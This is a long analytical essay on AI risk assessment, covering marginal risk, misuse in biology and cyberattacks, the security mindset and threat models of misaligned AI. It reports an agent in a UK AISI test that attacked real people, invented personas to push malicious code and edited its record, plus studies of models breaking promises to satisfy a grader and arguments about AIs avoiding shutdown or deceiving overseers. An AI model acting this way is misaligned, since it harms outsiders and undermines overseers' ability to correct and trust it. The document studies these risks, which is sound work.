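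In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that threat modeling is the wrong tool for harms like this. In Khlaaf's usage, security protects a system from threats in its environment, which endanger its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Safety protects the environment from hazards, which are conditions that can lead the system to cause harm, whether or not anyone intends it. A system can do exactly what its designers wanted and still be hazardous, so checking that it meets their intentions doesn't show that it is safe.

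Khlaaf instead proposes stating the conditions a system is designed for, then looking for hazards within them. A self-driving car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm. General-purpose models come with no such statement, and Khlaaf thinks they have too many uses for their risks to be evaluated as a whole. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), most organizations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

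Misuse is hard to classify under this distinction because it involves a human adversary, but the model is only the tool. A fraudster chooses the victim, rewords the request when the model refuses, and looks for whatever the developer overlooked. Estimating how often a model gives ordinary users harmful answers would not account for this behavior. Khlaaf allows for this by granting that a threat can count as a type of hazard and that threat modeling can be part of a wider safety assessment.

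Most developers draw the boundary of a threat model around their own servers, and the objection is right that such a threat model can't represent a harm that happens in someone else's bank account. But analysts can draw the boundary around the bank customers instead, and then the fraudster is an ordinary adversary with a new resource, the AI model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, recommends roughly this approach, in which evaluators identify who the actor is, what that actor can already do, which bottleneck the AI model removes, and which physical constraints remain.

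### Marginal risk

What the actor can already do matters because people committed fraud long before language models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built a framework around the difference, which they call marginal risk: the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools and information. They based it on threat modeling in computer security and designed it for open models, whose weights anyone can download. In symbols:

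marginal risk = risk with the model − risk at the baseline

The framework has six steps, which an example with invented numbers can illustrate.

1. **Identify the threat.** A gang emails companies' accounts departments, pretending to be a supplier with a new bank account.
2. **Estimate the existing risk.** Without the model, the gang writes 10,000 tailored emails a month.
3. **Describe the existing defenses.** Filters stop 90% of the emails, so 1,000 arrive. They fool 2% of their readers, which makes 20 frauds. At $5,000 each, the loss is $100,000 a month.
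4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** With the model, the gang writes 30,000 emails and fools 3% of those who receive them. Filters still stop 90%, leaving 90 frauds and a loss of $450,000. The marginal risk is $350,000 a month.
5. **Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk.** Companies start phoning suppliers to confirm new bank details, which prevents 80% of the frauds. Eighteen remain, costing $90,000.
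6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The estimate assumes that filters catch the model's emails as often as human ones. If they stop only 80%, the final loss is $180,000.

After step 5, the model adds $70,000 a month to the loss, because the phone calls would have worked on the old emails too, cutting the loss without the model to $20,000. The loss is still $10,000 lower than before the model existed, but that difference measures the change over time rather than the model's effect.

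Kapoor and colleagues applied the six-step framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. In their own assessments, they judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, where attackers already had good tools. They found considerable added risk in fake sexual images of real people, because the models let non-experts make such images and the existing defenses were weak. The framework helps distinguish such cases, but it doesn't include a way to weigh a model's benefits against its risks, and Kapoor and colleagues say it can't cover dangers that nobody has yet imagined.

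*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that policymakers "center their calculus" on marginal risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) supports using marginal risk for harms that already exist, but recommends measuring the increase in absolute terms, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks.

### Small steps from a moving baseline

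Suppose ten companies each agree to release a model only if it adds no more than 5 units of risk compared with what is already available. If each model adds exactly 5, every release passes and the total risk rises by 50. If the companies had all measured risk against the world before AI, with a limit of 20, the fifth release would have failed.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* makes this objection and finds that developers do not consistently say which baseline they use. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for example, let it adjust its safeguards if another company released a similarly capable model without comparable safeguards.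 Williams and colleagues doubt that a regulator would let an aviation company loosen its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

The companies reasonably reply that if a dangerous capability is already freely available, one company's strict safeguards may burden it heavily without protecting anyone. OpenAI also said that it would stay more protective than the other developer and would lower its safeguards only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. But a company would have to know how capable the competitor's model is and how well it is safeguarded, and companies struggle to measure these things even for their own models. The risk may also grow with the number of users, in which case a second unsafe model would add to it.

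The two ways of counting risk can give very different results. A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, argued that with only a few developers, each must account for a large share of the total risk. A commenter replied with a hypothetical case in which each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and the first such AI has a 90% chance of doing so. The chance of disaster is 86.4% with two developers and 89.28% with three, so the third adds only 2.88 percentage points.

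The commenter's arithmetic is correct, but any of the three could call itself the third. Their separate marginal risks add up to less than 9 of the 89 points, which leaves about 80 points not attributed to any of them. Marginal risk is useful to a company that wants to know what difference its own release makes. A government judging whether the total risk is acceptable would do better with a baseline fixed at a date before these models existed, because marginal risk doesn't measure the total.

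### Biology: how much help is too much?

The early evidence on biological weapons was reassuring. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which language models did not significantly increase people's access to the information needed for an attack, compared with the internet alone. They add that information may not be the main obstacle.

Later trials gave less consistent results. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a small trial in which people wrote plans related to acquiring biological weapons. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested practical work instead. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of laboratory tasks with the internet alone or with language models as well. In the group with models,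 5.2% completed the core series, compared with 6.6% of the group without.

Skeptics infer that a better plan on paper doesn't make someone a capable laboratory worker. The second trial, which is closer to the real bottleneck than the first, supports them. But the percentages represent only about four people in one group and five in the other, too few to rule out a meaningful effect. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. The researchers estimated that models increased success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a reduction in success) to 2.62.

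Anthropic had already acted under that kind of uncertainty. Williams and colleagues recount that the company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, called ASL-3, while it was still determining whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. People who favor such precautions argue that when the possible harm is an epidemic, a developer should have to show that its model doesn't help someone cause one. Skeptics want evidence that a model provides such help before anyone restricts useful research.

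The two sides could accept every number above and still disagree, because they assign the burden of proof differently. The precautionary side has the better case on the newest models, since a trial of novices using models from mid-2025 provides little evidence about trained biologists or the much stronger models of late 2026. The trial is still evidence against claims that the models of 2025 had already made laboratory skill unnecessary.

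### Cyberattacks: more of the same

In cybersecurity, the evidence comes from real attacks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September 2026 in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

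Some people find this reassuring. They argue that defenders already know how to counter familiar attacks and can use the same models to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Kapoor and colleagues made a similar argument in 2024, when they knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models to automate the search for flaws. They said their conclusion depended on defenders keeping their better access to the best tools and investing in using them, and on the balance between attack and defense not shifting dramatically.

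The other side points out that an attack doesn't have to be new to do more damage. In the invented example, nothing about the gang's emails was new, but losses more than quadrupled because the gang sent more of them and wrote them better. Many organizations also lack "good security practice." RAND noted in 2024 that automated scans found known vulnerabilities or other security issues in about 40% of websites. It also described criminals who, between 2015 and 2018, were still using flaws identified in 2010–2012. Cheaper attacks also make it worth targeting victims who used to be too small.

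The agency's finding fits the second reading better. Marginal risk is about added harm, and speed, cost and persistence all affect how much harm attackers do. The finding doesn't show how many of the attacks would have happened without AI, so it can't be used to measure the increase. But "not novel" is mainly useful to defenders for choosing remedies, and is poor evidence that the added risk is small.

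CTC Sentinel (2026) reports that a US executive order of June 2, 2026 directed agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set a threshold for special treatment. Such a test can identify a model that makes one attacker unusually capable, but it could easily miss a cheap, mediocre model that thousands of attackers use at once.

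## The AI itself as the adversary

So far every adversary has been a person, and the model has been the target or the tool. Some alignment researchers treat the model itself as the adversary, even when nobody is attacking it. Their argument starts from Bruce Schneier's security mindset. Schneier once opened a toy ant farm with a friend and found a card for ordering ants by mail instead of the ants themselves. The friend was surprised that ants could come by mail, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anyone he named.

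### Selection without malice

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied this habit to AI in 2017. In his fictional dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, published by MIRI, a security expert explains why secure software is much harder to write than software that merely works.

Suppose a program takes in one kilobyte at a time, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs, and 10¹⁰⁰ of those make it misbehave. Only one input in 10²³⁰⁰ is bad, so a program that received a billion random inputs per second would not meet a bad one before the end of the universe. Someone who understands the program and looks for a bad input may still find one. The attacker's ill will has nothing to do with it. The difficulty comes from selection, and anything that selects for rare states will cause it. Yudkowsky's argument about AI then runs roughly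 as follows:

1. A complex design has rare states in which it does things its designers did not intend.
2. Chance almost never reaches those states, but a process that selects for them can.
3. A capable AI searches for the actions that best serve its goal, and some of those actions may run through such states.
4. The search can cover actions that the designers never imagined.

If all four hold, designers need an argument for safety that depends on few assumptions and holds whatever the AI's search finds. They can't make the AI safe by guessing what the search will find and blocking it.

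The argument depends most on its third premise. Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, a page from a wiki on alignment, supports this premise with the example of AIXI, a mathematical design for an agent that maximizes a reward signal. Marcus Hutter, who designed AIXI, imagined that people would train the agent by controlling the signal. His student Nick Hay pointed out that the agent would get more reward by seizing control of the signal. This would not be a malfunction, because AIXI is designed only to maximize the signal. But nobody can build AIXI, and a real model may not maximize any one thing the way AIXI does.

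Yudkowsky distinguishes the security mindset from "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining attacks and blocking each one. An ordinary paranoid programmer worries that someone will read the file of users' passwords, so they encrypt the file and hide the key elsewhere. But the computer can still recover the passwords, so an attacker may be able to make it recover them. Hiding seven keys in seven places barely helps, because an attacker who finds two has probably found a way to read the whole disk.

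A programmer with the security mindset doesn't assume that the password file will stay secret. The computer stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. At login, it hashes what the user types and compares the result with the stored hash, so a thief who copies the file still doesn't have a password to type in.

Yudkowsky once applied the same reasoning when someone doubted that an AI could improve itself dangerously fast overnight. He answered that designers shouldn't have to guess the speed. The system should measure its own improvement and, if that exceeds a set limit, suspend itself until a programmer approves. This design doesn't assume a particular speed, but it still depends on the measurement being right.

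The password example also makes the argument look a little stronger than it is. Programmers can hash passwords because cryptographers had already found functions that are hard to reverse, and alignment researchers have no equivalent tool. "Make fewer assumptions" is a good way to test a design, but it doesn't tell researchers how to create one. The sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, adds that engineers can't add robustness afterwards. The expert in the dialogue guesses that a secure version of a novel system takes at least two more years or 50% more time, whichever is less, so a competitor who skips the precautions will be faster.

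### Not running the search

The non-adversarial principle turns this reasoning into a design rule: developers should never run a computation that searches for ways to hurt them. If an AI has an off switch, they should first consider how to build an AI that wants the switch to exist, and only then how to guard the switch. Arbital's Omni Test checks whether the AI would hurt people if it knew everything and could do anything. If it would, the developers are relying on the AI's limited knowledge and power to keep people safe.

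The principle allows containment as a fallback. Engineers build a concrete shell around a nuclear reactor in case the core melts, but no operator intends the core to melt. Similarly, developers may keep an AI off the internet, as the draft SL5 standard would, but their plan should not depend on the isolation working. A plan in which the AI looks for a way out and finds none depends on the designers having thought of every way out.

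Nobody knows how to follow this rule for a capable AI, and its proponents call that a major open problem. For example, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee can't do so once someone has switched it off, so a good enough search for ways to fetch coffee will include ways to avoid being switched off. If the designers forbid it to block the switch, the search may turn up the nearest thing they forgot to forbid, such as talking the owner out of pressing it. Useful searches therefore contain searches that people don't want, and this argument is so general that the problem tends to reappear wherever designers patch it.

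### Does anything think back?

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at around 5%, rejected the comparison with security in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023). He argued that a defense that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none because attackers adapt, whereas a training method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time will keep doing so because nothing in the training process is trying to defeat it. Users do attack ChatGPT, Pope noted, but ChatGPT wasn't trying to jailbreak itself. Pope also thinks machine learning tolerates careless changes that would ruin a secure system. Swapping two nearby layers of a language model does little damage, while swapping steps of a cryptographic protocol usually produces nonsense.

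A critic replied that security differs from other engineering because the system is "thinking back", and that a trained AI may do this even if the training process doesn't. Pope agreed that a misaligned AI would be an adversary and that the security mindset would then be appropriate. The critic agreed that training itself isn't trying to trick anyone. They still disagreed about how often training produces a misaligned AI. The critic thought alignment was a narrow target that most choices of data and feedback would miss, so developers need the security mindset while making those choices. Pope thought large pretrained models had already made enormous progress on generalizing as people intend.

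That makes the question empirical, which is an improvement on arguing over analogies. A commenter on the Arbital page had similarly argued that it is reasonable to assume a system built to maximize something may do so extremely well, but "considerably more speculative" that any impressive use of training may produce a hostile superintelligence with a goal of its own. Yudkowsky answered that training for one goal usually does produce a system with a somewhat different one, and that an advanced system might hide the difference.

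### Threat models as stories of catastrophe

In the slides *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, DeepMind researcher Shah says that a threat model in alignment needs two parts. The development model describes how people build a powerful AI, and the risk model describes how that AI leads to existential catastrophe.

Many stories about AI risk describe how powerful AI would be built or why it would be dangerous, but not both. The story that an AI maximizing a fixed goal would seek power suggests remedies such as weaker optimization, but nobody can say how likely it is without an account of how such an AI would be built. The claim that powerful AI will come from language models leaves out why it would be dangerous. In Shah's own threat model, neural networks trained on many tasks develop general skills. When the world changes, as in a pandemic, the system adapts competently but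 stops doing what people want. Shah judged that the field did not yet have compelling examples of either part of a threat model.

In its 2022 *Threat Model Literature Review*, DeepMind's safety team sorted other people's threat models by technical cause and by the path to catastrophe. One technical cause, specification gaming, is bad behavior that a model learns because the training feedback rewarded it, as when a model trained to make money learns to manipulate markets. Another, goal misgeneralization, is competent pursuit of an unintended goal in situations unlike those seen in training. In a well-known example, described in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead.

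The distinction between the two causes is not entirely clean. Under the team's definition, a failure counts as specification gaming if even one of a huge number of rewards was bad, even if that reward made no difference. The team acknowledged this drawback.

One path to catastrophe is misaligned power-seeking, in which a system with an unintended goal gathers power because power helps with almost any goal. In the other, catastrophe comes from several systems that people depend on and can't easily stop. Five of the threat models combined both technical causes with power-seeking, and the team took this as a sign that researchers agree more than they seem to. Some of that agreement may come from how the team chose its sources. It picked popular writings in which the main source of risk is technical and left out catastrophes that come mainly from people's poor decisions about using AI.

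The team's own consensus model belongs to the same group. In it, developers scale up deep learning and fine-tune it with human feedback, and a system emerges that chooses plans by their outcomes, has a goal nobody intended, and deceives its overseers until it can take power. The consensus model most closely resembles a scenario by Ajeya Cotra, in which a model called Alex learns how its human evaluators think, behaves well while they are in control, and seeks power once their control slips. The team asked which story is most likely *if* misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe, so the consensus model is not an estimate of how likely the catastrophe is.

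### Multiplying to 5%

Joe Carlsmith did try to estimate that probability in a 2021 report that the DeepMind team reviewed. His argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best people at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand how power over people would help those plans. He divided the argument into six claims.

| Claim, assuming all the claims above it | Probability |
|---|---|
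| By 2070, people can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
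| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

The result is about 5%. Carlsmith treated it as a lower bound, since a catastrophe could also happen even if one of the assumptions were false. By May 2022, he had raised the estimate to over 10%.

The *Threat Model Literature Review* favors dividing the argument into claims because this shows where people disagree. Someone who is now sure that such systems are possible can replace the first 65% with 100% and get about 8%. But the review also suggests that multiplying may make the result too low, because people are reluctant to give any claim a probability near 100%. Someone who gave all six claims 90% would get only 53%.

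Their more serious complaint is that the argument has no development model. It includes no explanation of how developers arrive at such systems, and little about recent machine learning or whether the systems would seek power by default. That matters most for the third claim, which Pope and the critic left open. At 40%, it is as low as any claim in the table.

### Is deception an unnecessary assumption?

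A commenter on DeepMind's consensus threat model thought that its account of disaster didn't need the AI to have a secret plan. Training with human feedback rewards whatever people approve of, so it already rewards actions that fool them. An AI could pick up deceptive habits this way without any such plan, much as people often mislead others by first deceiving themselves. If disaster can follow without the plan, the commenter argued, the simpler story is more likely.

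One of the team answered that the story with the fewest assumptions is "doom happens", which is useless. A detail is worth adding if scenarios that include it account for much of the probability of catastrophe and if it suggests a remedy. The team member guessed that catastrophes from misalignment were about 20 times as likely to involve explicit deception as not. Deception also suggests a remedy, because if a model computes somewhere that deceiving people is the better option, developers can try to extract that information.

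Another reader objected that a model that merely likes to deceive would fool some people and stop there. The commenter replied that companies would eventually use AI to run most things, and that systems that gain influence through deception would tend to make more money. On this account, market competition would favor deceptive systems even if no single system aimed to gain power.

The commenter is right about the logic, since adding a condition can never make a story more probable. But the team was looking for research projects, and a narrower story can be more useful for that than a broad one when it makes clear what researchers should look for. The choice between the two stories depends heavily on the 20-to-1 odds, which are a guess.

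### An agent that attacked real people

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, gave seven models a simulated network to break into. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people or organizations in 10 of the 122 runs. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), those 17 actions occurred in 9 of the model's 43 runs. In the worst case, the agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

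The testers had left internet access on and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, a combination that isn't available to the public. They also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within its limits, but in others the agent had all the instructions it needed and still exceeded its limits.

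UK AISI concluded that the agent did all this to complete its task. This behavior fits Yudkowsky's premises closely, because the agent searched for ways to solve a puzzle and found options the testers had not imagined. It fits the consensus model less well, because the agent deceived people for the sake of the assigned task, and none of the agents tried to break out of the test environment.

The model may have believed that the people were part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the scenario in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

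These results make an innocent misunderstanding less likely, but they don't rule it out. The targets in the replays really were simulated, so a model could reach the right conclusion for a bad reason. Newer models behaved better, but they also said more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of the test.

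Such incidents seem to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases like four earlier ones in which Claude models had gained access to outsiders' systems. The search found no others as severe. But its first stage looked only for signs of internet access, so it would have missed misbehavior inside a closed environment. Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested for such misbehavior more directly in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). They checked whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case.

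### Pleasing the grader

In a July 2026 study, Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI test whether training can give a model an aim that its developers didn't intend, which is an earlier step in the scenario. This is hard to test because a model that aims to do what its developers want behaves the same as one that aims for a high score, as long as the grader rewards the right things.

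To separate them, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then got a coding task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, without safety training.

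| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. This casts doubt on Pope's suggestion that developers can avoid bad goals by not rewarding bad actions. A model that follows the grader is also fully rewarded for good actions, so good feedback alone may never reveal its goal. The study partly supports both sides of the deception dispute. Ordinary training was enough to produce the behavior, as the commenter expected, but the later model's reasoning often mentioned the conflict between what its developers wanted and what the grader rewarded, the kind of knowledge the DeepMind team hoped to extract.

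Critics think researchers read too much into behavior like this. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues compared studies of AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argued that the ape researchers attributed human traits too readily, relied on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and that researchers studying scheming risk making the same mistakes.

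The warning applies to much of the Mythos 5 evidence, where investigators have to infer what a model believed from what it wrote. It also applies to the sample transcripts that Højmark and colleagues print, which they say they picked for effect. It applies less to their main result, which compares two copies of a model that differ only in what they learned about the grader, and doesn't depend on inferring what the model believed. But the experiment covers versions of o3 that OpenAI had not yet given safety training, so it can't show whether such training would remove the habit of following the grader or only teach the model what safety graders score highly.
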